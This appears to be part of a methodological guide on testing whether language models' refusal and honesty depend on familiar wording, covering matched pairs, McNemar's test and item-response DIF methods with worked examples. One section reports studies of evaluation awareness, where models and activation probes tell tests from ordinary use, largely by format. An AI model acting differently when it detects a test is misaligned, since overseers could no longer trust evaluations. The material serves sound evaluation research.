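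Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using different passages and questions in its real and fictitious halves, since the difference in questions could explain the whole gap it reported. They also found that replacing half of the entities hurt accuracy more than replacing all of them, probably because invented facts about real people conflict with what the model has learned. Replacing every name in an item is therefore safer.

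Invented names keep the meaning constant only if the prompt supplies all the relevant facts. "What is the capital of France?" has an answer, but the honest response to "What is the capital of Norlandia?" is that there is no such place, so the two questions test different things. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) includes questions like these, along with questions about obscure real places, such as Nauru, and real places whose names might sound invented, such as Vanuatu. A model that denies that Vanuatu exists may be relying on how the name sounds.

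An evaluator can also measure how artificial the names seem. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), an annotator who had not seen the models' answers scored each invented name for how made-up and how realistic it looked. The paper's main correlation stayed positive after adjusting for these scores.

### Stock scenarios and new ones

A new scenario should keep the structure of the stock one while changing its setting, characters and details. *PRISON* (2025) rewrote 60 crime scenes from films and found that none of the rewritten scenes could be matched to its source. This check is useful but limited, because a plot can be familiar even if nobody can name the film it came from.

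New test items can easily differ from the old ones in more than familiarity. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) drew 12 new moral scenarios from an unpublished database, which is a good way to avoid contamination, but it also removed morally loaded language that might hint at the answer. Removing that language suited its purpose of making a harder test. In a study of familiarity, however, any fall in the score could be due to either the unfamiliar scenarios or the missing hints.

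Even a careful rewrite may be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to familiarity. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this by rewriting little-known problems in the same way as well-known ones. A language model turns each mathematics problem into a template, a program that generates new values for it, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program must reproduce the known answer to the original problem before it is used to answer new ones.

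The November 2026 revision reports results for 16 models on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school problems, and AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used, so it is the control.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
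| Beyond-AIME: hard, little circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025: hard, circulated for less time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024: hard, widely circulated | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Subtracting the drop on the control from the drop on AIME 2024 leaves about 13.2 points that the rewriting process does not explain. All 16 models did worse on the fresh AIME problems from both years. The 2024 drop was about twice the 2025 drop, even though rewriting had changed the two sets by similar amounts. This ratio held when two other language models wrote the templates. These results are good evidence that the models were familiar with particular problems, but they don't confirm that the problems were in the training data, which Cheng and colleagues could not inspect.

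The GSM8K result is less informative because the models solved nearly all the problems in both versions. Familiarity also affected some models more than others. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

No program can compute the right response to a moral dilemma, so a behavioural evaluation needs human raters in place of the answer program. The control is easier to adapt, because an evaluator can write 50 unpublished items and reword them in the same way as the public ones. If scores on these items also fall by 4 points, the rewording probably accounts for about 4 points of the main gap.

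### Crossing format with context

The skipper example is flawed because the wording changed along with the scenario: "skipper" and "coiled" are rarer words than "boss" and "finished". A crossed design avoids this by using every combination of wording and scenario.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for this ability with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. These differ in format as well as context. Benchmark questions follow rigid templates, such as multiple choice, while users write freely, so the probe could succeed by detecting the template.

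Devbunova varied format and context independently and matched the benchmark questions and user requests in length. The table gives the share of each group that two probes labelled as tests. The standard probe was trained only on the first and third groups, and the other on all four.

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
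| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Casual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Casual | Use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format rather than the register, since rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without a template had almost no effect. The language model that rewrote the requests also sometimes filled in answers. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests.

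The second probe's success is weaker evidence. Devbunova tested one model with eight billion parameters, and all the casual test prompts came from a single dialogue dataset. A probe could label all of them correctly by recognising that dataset's style, without detecting anything about testing.

A June 2026 follow-up by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same prompts to measure how well open models could themselves tell tests from ordinary use. The best AUC was 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing. The best had been 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, which did not separate format from context. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on those transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, so most of its apparent awareness was probably sensitivity to format.

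However, format does not explain everything. On a different set of questions, Nayan and colleagues found that rewording pushed some models' answers below chance, while probes trained on the models' activations for the original wording still distinguished the two contexts with AUCs of at least 0.98.

The same design can separate wording from scenario in a behavioural test. Suppose a model answers honestly at these rates:

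| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Stock scenario | 90% | 86% |
| New scenario | 80% | 76% |

Rare wording lowers the score by 4 points in either scenario, and a new scenario lowers it by 10 points with either wording. If the last figure were 60%, the two kinds of unfamiliarity would compound each other, and testing wording and scenario separately would not have shown this.

### Neutral swaps that change frequency

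Some substitutions change a test item's familiarity even though the two versions look equivalent. Tests of social bias often insert different group names into a fixed sentence and check whether the model's response changes. In American English, writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White. Linguists call the category that goes unstated "unmarked". For example, the usual counterpart of "Black president" is "president" rather than "White president".

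Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, asked models to classify sentences that named one of six racial groups as positive, neutral or negative. Many of the models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than they did sentences about other groups. The researchers suspect that the explicit word "White" causes errors by making these sentences unusual. They found similar irregularities for the unmarked categories of gender and sexuality.

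This explanation is a conjecture. Testing it would probably require training a model on text that names every group equally often. The models in the study were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Still, the risk is easy to reduce. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing a version with no label ("a CEO") beside the labelled one ("a White CEO"), though models may not treat the unlabelled version as referring only to White people. After swapping a word, an evaluator should also count how often the whole phrase occurs, not just the new word.

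### Checking the pairs

Independent raters should judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. They should judge separately whether the possible harm is equally severe, because a paraphrase can keep the literal request but make the danger seem more remote. Raters should not know which version is meant to be familiar. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 of their rewrites. Both reviewers agreed that every rewrite kept the central conflict, but only 94% passed all five checks, which also covered coherence and unintended changes.

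The model also has to understand both versions. To check this, the evaluator can ask it in a separate conversation to restate the request in plain words or say who might be hurt. People's understanding needs a similar check when the words are very rare. Three native speakers judged a sample of *FreqBLiMP* sentences. For the sentence types on which models did worse with rarer words, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. Unknown words accounted for 1.8% of the undecided cases with common words and 53.8% of those with the rarest. When the researchers kept only items on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended answer, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so part of the apparent frequency effect had come from unclear items.

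Running the same prompt again shows how often the model's response changes by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and on 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends at least three runs per prompt. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models' verdicts changed between repeat runs in 4% to 13% of cases, so noise accounts for most of the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits, but not for most of the 24.3% that changed with point of view.

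Random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in an average. When Nayan and colleagues sent models identical harmless prompts under different experimental labels, the compliance rate differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average. The choice of scorer made more difference. Across 140 combinations of model and framing, such as telling the model that a harmful request was hypothetical, a language-model judge found 21 significant effects and a keyword search found one. A keyword search may miss unusually worded refusals, so a person should score a sample of responses to each version of the paired items.

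The last check is a positive control, an edit that does change the meaning. It is needed because a model that ignores meaning could show no familiarity gap and so look consistent. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios and asked people and models to rate them from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In one scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which the edit changed to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, human ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

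Newer models may do better, but the check takes little work. If a model's responses stay the same after about twenty edits that change the right response, a small familiarity gap is not evidence of a stable disposition.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 matched pairs of harmful requests that differ only in wording:

| | Unfamiliar version refused | Unfamiliar version answered | Total |
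|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar version refused | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Familiar version answered | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The model refuses 174 of the 200 familiar versions (87%) and 156 of the unfamiliar ones (78%), a familiarity gap of 9 percentage points. In 170 pairs, both versions get the same result, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30. The model refuses only the familiar version in 24 of those pairs and only the unfamiliar version in 6.

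McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether a split this uneven could easily arise by chance. If familiarity made no difference, each of the 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the expected split would be 15 to 15. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10.8 or more about once in a thousand. A 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 14 points. Treating the pairs as two separate samples of 200 would give a statistic of only 5.6, because differences in difficulty between requests would add noise.

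The test assumes the pairs are independent. If the evaluator had made them by rewording 20 requests in ten ways each, the result would look more certain than it is. Tighidet and colleagues handled the same problem by resampling whole documents, with all their questions, to calculate confidence intervals.

A significant result does not identify the cause of the gap. Suppose a comprehension test shows that the model misread the unfamiliar version in 10 of the 24 pairs and in none of the others. Without those 10 pairs, the split is 14 to 6 and the statistic is 3.2, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The significance test also does not show which refusal rate better reflects the model's disposition. The tone of the familiar wording may have triggered refusals, or the unfamiliar wording may have hidden the danger.

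The size of the gap is also a poor basis for comparing models, because the same increase in item difficulty produces a smaller gap when the pass rate is close to 100%. In the simple latent-trait model, where the chance of a pass depends on θ − b, a fall from 87% to 78% corresponds to an increase of about 0.64 in item difficulty, if all the items are equally hard. For a model that refuses 98% of the familiar versions, the same increase would lower refusal only to about 96%, a gap of less than 2 points.

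## Testing whether an item works differently when it is familiar

A familiarity gap averages a model's behaviour over many pairs, so it doesn't show which requests depend on familiar wording. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can show this because they examine one item at a time, comparing test-takers matched on the latent trait, θ.

### Deciding what the groups are

Familiarity depends on both the item and the model, so the same model can be in the high-exposure group for a request about poisoning and the low-exposure group for one about tax fraud. An evaluator therefore has to define the groups separately for every item, whereas a pupil taking a school test stays in the same group for every question. There are three ways to define the groups.

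An evaluator can compare models that had more exposure to the item with models that had less. To form the two groups, the evaluator counts the item's key phrases in each model's pretraining corpus and splits the models at the median count. This method is the closest to the differential item functioning (DIF) testing used in schools. But models with different corpora usually also differ in size, developer and alignment training, and any of these could cause a difference between the two groups' results.

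An evaluator can also give both versions of a matched pair to the same models and treat them as one item in two conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used this design with translations. About 100 models answered the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. After adjustment for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. For knowledge questions in Swahili, the figure was 69%.

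Matching is difficult in this design because a model's ability in Swahili is not the same as its ability in English. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, and measured the other items against them. This method treats any effect shared by all the items in a language as part of the language's general difficulty, which removes it from the results. That suits a study of translation, but an evaluator who matched familiar and unfamiliar versions this way would lose the average effect of familiarity, which is usually what they want to know. To keep that effect, they need neutral anchor items that every model answers in the same form.

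The remaining design uses the amount of exposure as a continuous covariate. Splitting models at the median can treat a phrase seen 1,000 times the same as one seen a million times, and a covariate preserves that difference. Using the covariate requires a more complex statistical model than the two-group tests do.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel published their test in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test questions at the Educational Testing Service (ETS). The evaluator sorts test-takers into bands by score, so that everyone in a band has roughly the same level of the trait, and compares the two groups within each band.

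Suppose 120 models receive a harmful request, and refusing counts as a pass. The evaluator sorts the models into three bands by how many other harmful requests they refused. Each band contains 20 models with high exposure to the request's wording and 20 with low exposure.

| Trait band | High exposure: passed, failed | Low exposure: passed, failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 10 | 6, 14 | 2.33 |
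| Middle | 15, 5 | 10, 10 | 3.00 |
| High | 18, 2 | 15, 5 | 3.00 |

The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of failures. In the middle band they are 3 for the high-exposure models and 1 for the low-exposure models, which gives an odds ratio of 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one common odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the passes and failures in the high-exposure group, C and D are those in the low-exposure group, and N is the number of models in the band. N is 40 in every band here, so it cancels out:

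α = (140 + 150 + 90) / (60 + 50 + 30) = 380 / 140 = 2.71

Among models about equally disposed to refuse, those with more exposure to this request's wording have 2.71 times the odds of refusing it. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that exposure made no difference.

Comparing only within bands separates DIF from impact, which is a real difference in the trait. If most of the high-exposure models had been in the top band, they would have refused more often overall even with an odds ratio of 1 in every band. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) describes the principle as the need to "compare the comparable". ETS also measures the size of an effect with a simpler statistic, called standardization, which averages the gaps in pass rates across the bands. The gaps here are 20, 25 and 15 percentage points, so the average is 20.

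To test whether chance could explain the result, the evaluator works out how many passes the high-exposure models would have if exposure made no difference. They are half of each band, so they would have half of its passes: 8, 12.5 and 16.5, or 37 in total. They actually have 43. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|43 − 37| − 0.5)² / V = 30.25 / 6.35 ≈ 4.8

The 0.5 corrects for passes being whole numbers. V is the variance expected by chance, calculated as the sum over the bands of (20 × 20 × passes × failures) / (40² × 39). Chance alone produces a value of 4.8 or more about 3% of the time.

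An evaluator who tests 200 items in this way should expect about ten false alarms at the 5% level. *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on DIF for biology teachers, recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

### Applying the ETS categories

ETS converts the common odds ratio to its own scale, called delta:

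Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

The natural logarithm of 2.71 is almost exactly 1, so Δ is −2.35. The minus sign means that the item is harder for the low-exposure group. Martinková and colleagues set out the three ETS categories, which depend on both the size of Δ and its statistical significance:

- Category A (negligible): Δ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, or not significantly different from 0.
- Category C (large): Δ is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.
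- Category B (moderate): everything else.

The worked item's Δ of 2.35 is easily large enough for category C, but its standard error is about 0.99. The estimate is therefore only 1.36 standard errors above 1, less than the 1.645 required for significance at the 5% level, so the item belongs in category B. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.2 to 6.2, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. With the same pass rates, the evaluator would need about 180 models instead of 120 to put the item in category C.

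A flagged item can still be a good one. Martinková and colleagues describe a question about childhood illnesses, from a Czech medical school entrance test, on which women did better than equally able men. Experts attributed this to the time Czech women spend with children. They kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses, however they learn about them.

### Logistic regression and effects that change with the trait

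The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss an effect that reverses direction. Suppose the high-exposure models pass another item 10, 12 and 14 times in the three bands, and the low-exposure models pass it 6, 12 and 18 times. Exposure helps in the bottom band and hurts in the top one, but the common odds ratio is 264/264, or 1.

Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF. With uniform DIF, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of the trait. In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers introduced a method based on logistic regression that can detect both. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out as three models of increasing complexity:

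- M0: logit P = β₀ + β₁T
- M1: logit P = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G
- M2: logit P = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃(T × G)

Here logit P is the logarithm of the odds of passing, T is the test score and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If M1 fits significantly better than M0, the item has uniform DIF of size β₂. If M2 fits significantly better than M1, the group's advantage changes with the score, so the DIF is non-uniform. When M1 is fitted to the refusal item with a separate intercept for each band, the odds ratio is about 2.7, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel figure. The odds ratios for the separate bands are similar (2.33, 3.00 and 3.00), so there is little reason to prefer M2.

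*A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found in simulations that logistic regression was better than Mantel-Haenszel at detecting non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF) and as good at detecting uniform DIF. However, for very difficult, highly discriminating items, the logistic regression test statistic did not follow its expected distribution. Paek simulated a 41-item test with 100 to 500 people in each group and found that separate tests for uniform and non-uniform DIF detected more DIF than a single combined test. An evaluator who has a reason to expect one pattern should therefore test for it directly. Paek also found that the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit, consistently performed better than the Wald test that Rogers and Swaminathan had used.

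There is some reason to expect familiarity to have non-uniform effects. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that contaminated questions are easier and distinguish less well between weak and strong models. Memorised answers would have this effect, because weak models could also answer correctly. But this compares different questions, which may have differed in these ways before any model saw them. Familiarity could have a similar effect in a refusal test, where a stock phrase might prompt refusals from models with little general tendency to refuse.

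### Comparing item parameters with Lord's test

Both tests so far match models on an observed score, which is only an estimate of θ. Frederic Lord's chi-square test works with the latent trait itself. It usually starts from the two-parameter model, which extends the simple model by giving each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty, b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates test-takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if *a* = 2 and 62% if *a* = 0.5.

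The evaluator fits this model separately to the high-exposure and low-exposure groups, uses anchor items to put both sets of estimates on one scale, and asks whether an item's parameters differ by more than their standard errors allow. For difficulty alone, the statistic is:

χ² = (b_high − b_low)² / (SE_high² + SE_low²)

If the difficulty is −0.5 for the high-exposure group and 0.5 for the low-exposure group, each with a standard error of 0.3, the statistic is 1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6, above the usual threshold of 3.84. The full test compares a and b together, accounts for the correlation between their estimates, and has a threshold of 5.99. DIF is uniform if only b differs between the groups and non-uniform if a differs.

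The chi-square test is sensitive to how the evaluator estimates θ. McLaughlin and Drasgow (1987), in *Lord's chi-square test of item bias*, simulated groups of 250 and 1,000 people answering 50 items with no DIF. The chi-square test produced up to 11 times the intended number of false positives when they estimated trait levels and item parameters together, but close to the intended number when they used the true trait levels. Kim, Cohen and Kim (1994), in *An investigation of Lord's procedure for the detection of differential item functioning*, compared later results with these. They found too many false positives with the three-parameter model, which adds a chance of guessing correctly, and slightly too few with the two-parameter model.

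Few behavioural evaluations include enough models for this approach. Even with about 100 models, Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty for differential item functioning (DIF), because the discrimination estimates hardly agreed between languages. The average rank correlation between languages was about 0.10 for discrimination, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty.

| Test | Most suitable use | Number of models | Main limitation |
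|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Two exposure groups and an effect expected to run in one direction | Works with small groups | Can miss an effect that reverses across trait bands |
| Logistic regression | Effects that change with the trait, or a continuous measure of exposure | Paek's simulations start at 100 per group | Usually matches on an observed score |
| Lord's chi-square | Large pools where differences in both a and b matter | About 500 per group for the three-parameter version | False positives depend on the estimation method |

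The R package described in *A general framework and an R package* (Magis, Béland and colleagues, 2010) includes these tests, so evaluators don't have to program them. For most current evaluations, the Mantel-Haenszel test is a sensible start, with logistic regression as a check for non-uniform effects. If the two tests show effects in opposite directions, the evaluator should first look for a coding error.

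### Exposure as a continuous covariate

An evaluator with a familiarity measure for every combination of item and model can put it straight into the two-parameter model:

logit P(pass) = a_i(θ_j − b_i) + (δ + u_i + v_j) × f_ij

The subscript i stands for the item and j for the model. Without the second half, this is the ordinary two-parameter model, in which a_i is the item's discrimination, b_i its difficulty and θ_j the model's level of the trait. The other terms are:

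- f_ij is the familiarity of item i to model j, such as the base-10 logarithm of a phrase's rate per billion tokens in that model's corpus, minus the average. An item with f = 1 is ten times as frequent as average.
- δ is the average effect of a tenfold increase in frequency on the log-odds of passing.
- u_i is how far item i departs from that average. A large positive value marks an item whose result depends unusually heavily on familiarity.
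- v_j is model j's own dependence on familiarity, again relative to the average.

Both u_i and v_j average zero. Evaluators usually treat them as random draws from a normal distribution, since estimating every value freely would take far more data. They must also add a small constant to the counts of phrases that never occur, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

For comparing models, v_j may matter as much as θ_j. Suppose two models both have θ = 1.5, but δ + v is 0.2 for one and 1.0 for the other. On an item with a = 1, b = 0 and u = 0, both refuse 82% of the time at average familiarity, so they would score the same on a benchmark written entirely in ordinary phrases. When the wording is a hundred times rarer than average (f = −2), the model that depends less on familiarity still refuses 75% of the time, while the other refuses only 38% of the time.

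### Why the average effect can hide in item difficulty

A general word-frequency list assigns each item the same familiarity for every model. In that case f_ij becomes f_i, and the formula can be rearranged:

a_i(θ_j − b_i) + (δ + u_i + v_j)f_i = a_i(θ_j − b_i*) + v_j f_i

where b_i* = b_i − (δ + u_i)f_i / a_i

The average effect δ is now part of a new difficulty, b_i*. For an item with a = 1, u = 0 and f = 2, every model has the same chance of passing whether b = 0 and δ = 0.5 or b = −1 and δ = 0. The familiar item is easier, but however many models we test, we cannot tell from the data whether familiarity made it easier or whether it would have been easy anyway.

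An evaluator who treats any relationship between difficulty and familiarity as the effect of familiarity is assuming that the two are otherwise unrelated. This assumption is hard to defend for refusal, because the requests people write about most may also be the most blatantly dangerous.

Differences between models are easier to estimate. If one model refuses familiar requests more often than another but unfamiliar requests less often, this indicates a difference in v_j, provided the more familiar items are not also the more discriminating ones. A word-frequency list can therefore help identify which models depend most on familiarity, but it cannot be used to measure how much dependence they all share.

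Matched pairs solve the problem by holding difficulty constant. If the two versions share the same a_i and b_i, subtracting one from the other leaves:

logit P(familiar) − logit P(unfamiliar) = (δ + u_i + v_j) × (f_familiar − f_unfamiliar)

The result contains neither θ nor b. In the previous section's 200 refusal pairs, the model refused only the familiar version in 24 pairs and only the unfamiliar version in 6. That section used McNemar's test, which is the Mantel-Haenszel test with each pair as its own band and no 0.5 correction. The common odds ratio is 24/6 = 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. If the familiar phrases were 100 times as frequent as the unfamiliar ones, f differed by 2, so each tenfold increase in frequency added about 0.69 to the log-odds of refusal.

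The previous section's estimate of the total shift, 0.64, was smaller because it treated all the requests as equally hard. A model refuses some requests and answers others almost regardless of wording, which shrinks the average gap. Comparing within pairs avoids this. The result still describes a single model, so it estimates δ + v_j, and the evaluator needs several models to separate δ from v_j.

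Another solution is to compare models trained on different corpora, because the same item then has a different f for each model. Suppose a request about poisoning has f = 1 for model A and −1 for model B, while a request about tax fraud has the reverse. If δ is 0.5 and both items have a = 1, model A's log-odds exceed model B's by (θ_A − θ_B) + 1 on poisoning and by (θ_A − θ_B) − 1 on fraud. The items' difficulties cancel within each gap, and subtracting the second gap from the first cancels the models' traits and leaves 2. The same subtraction applied to f gives 4, so the estimate of δ is 2/4 = 0.5.

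The exposure pattern has to cross in this way because if model A's corpus contained both phrases ten times as often as model B's, model A would refuse both requests more and would appear to have a higher θ. The models should also be as alike as possible in other respects, since a developer whose corpus covers poisoning heavily may also have trained the model to refuse requests about it. A stronger design would further train copies of one model, each on a different, randomly chosen half of the phrases, so that the evaluator controls exposure instead of relying on existing differences.

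### DIF tests on language models so far

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares people with chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 Israeli high-school students and a 40-item quantitative entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. The researchers gave each test 20 times to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each item, they matched chatbots and people by their scores on all the other items.

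The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression, which also required a minimum effect size, flagged ten on each test. Two chemistry experts read the chemistry items flagged by logistic regression. The chatbots did better than equally able students on items that required applying formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and worse on several that involved diagrams or long calculations.

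Logistic regression and the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged the same 20 items, but in opposite directions for every one. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign of possible statistical artefacts. Noise should have left at least some of the items in agreement, so a reversed sign is a more likely explanation. The raw chemistry scores support this. On item 16, chatbots answered correctly 92% of the time and students 43%, and the two groups had similar scores overall, yet the Mantel-Haenszel result is listed as a chatbot disadvantage. All 17 chemistry items flagged by that test show the same reversal.

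Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times, so any flagged item was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged many items once or twice and several items four or five times, so they preferred logistic regression. But a test at the 5% level should flag a sound item in two or three of 50 runs, so these counts are not especially bad. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any of the 50 runs, which suggests that its minimum effect size prevented many of the false alarms. It was less reliable on three chemistry items that correlated poorly with the rest of the test, and Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such items.

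This study cannot isolate familiarity, because people and chatbots differ in almost every way. Zeinfeld and colleagues point out that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training, which would look like an advantage on those items. The 120 chatbot answer sheets also came from only six models, and repeated runs of one model are not independent test-takers.

Comparing language models with one another removes some of these differences. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five families of open models, including Llama and Qwen, on five tests of ability. They estimated each family's effect on each item and required each item's effects to add up to zero. Anything that makes an item easier for all five families therefore counts as part of the item's difficulty, for the same reason that δ can.

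Zheng and Yang then rescored the models on the half of the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF), keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five tests, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different model families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other changed places, compared with 11% to 25% when they used random halves of the same size. If familiarity produces DIF of similar size in refusal tests, a one-point lead in refusal between two developers' models may depend on which phrases the test's writers chose. But the model families differ in much more than training data, so these results do not show that exposure caused the reversals.

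The closest application to refusal is the audit of HarmBench by Stewart and colleagues. It matches models on their estimated disposition to refuse, then compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 that are mostly open-weight. Matching is essential for the second comparison because the closed models passed 78% of items on average and the others 51%, and much of that difference could be impact, meaning a real difference in the disposition to refuse. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies item response theory to the related problem of safety in several languages.

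Neither developer nor access type measures what was in a model's training data. As of December 2026, no published study appears to test honesty or refusal items for differential item functioning (DIF) with pretraining counts as the covariate. The methods and search tools exist, but few developers publish their training data, and models from the same developer often share most of it. A study would therefore have many items but very few distinct corpora.

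## Anchor items, small pools of models and other ways the test goes wrong

Even a study with hundreds of distinct training corpora could completely miss the effect of familiarity. Suppose exposure makes every item on a refusal test 0.8 logits (units of log-odds) easier for one group of models. In the simple latent-trait model, lowering every item's difficulty by 0.8 for those models gives the same results as raising each model's trait by 0.8. The exposed models therefore appear more disposed to refuse, and the analysis flags no items.

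*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF). It shows that the two explanations predict identical responses however many items or test-takers there are, so only extra assumptions can separate them.

If items differ in discrimination, the analysis can detect part of the familiarity effect, but the result is misleading. Suppose familiarity adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every item, and the analysis raises the exposed group's trait by 0.8 to compensate. An item with a discrimination of 1 then looks neutral. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 seems to favour the exposed models by 0.4, and one with a discrimination of 2 seems to disadvantage them by 0.8. An evaluator who removed the flagged items would keep those with average discrimination, which familiarity affects just as much.

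### Anchors need evidence from outside the test

DIF tests detect only differences between items. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items, three of which work alike for both groups. The table shows in logits how much easier each item is for the second group, and what happens if the evaluator wrongly uses item 5 as the anchor.

| | True difference | Estimate with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
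| Item 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error in the second group's average trait | 0 | +0.8 |

Both columns fit the data equally well and have the same gaps between items. For example, item 5 is 0.2 logits above item 4 in each. The responses therefore show that the items work differently from one another, but not which ones are faulty.

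The evaluator needs anchors that are equally familiar to both groups, and needs evidence of this other than the models' responses. Newly written items are the best candidates, because no model has trained on them. They can still contain stock phrases that one group has seen more often, so the evaluator should count how often each item's main phrases appear in each training corpus and keep the items whose rates are similar. The anchors must also measure the same disposition as the rest of the test. If the two groups do equally well on such anchors and the exposed group does 0.8 logits better on the benchmark, the evaluator attributes that advantage to the benchmark's items.

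One or two anchors are rarely enough. Suppose each group has 20 models, and each model has about an even chance of passing each anchor. A single anchor then places the groups on a common scale with a standard error of about 0.63 logits, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.8 logits reliably. Sixteen anchors reduce the standard error to about 0.16.

### How purification works and fails

Evaluators without trusted anchors often look for them in the data with a procedure called purification. They match test-takers on all the items, test each item for DIF, remove the flagged items from the matching score, and repeat until the set of flagged items stops changing.

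Purification works well when few items have DIF. Suppose three items out of ten are 0.8 logits easier for exposed models. Matching on all ten raises the exposed group's estimated trait by the average, 0.24 logits, so the three familiar items appear 0.56 too easy and the seven neutral ones 0.24 too hard. The familiar items have the larger apparent DIF, and removing them leaves the seven neutral items as sound anchors.

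If seven of the ten items are familiar, the average shift is 0.56, so the familiar items appear only 0.24 too easy, while the three neutral ones appear 0.56 too hard. Purification therefore removes the neutral items. The remaining seven all have the same shift, so the procedure stops, leaving only anchors that depend on familiarity.

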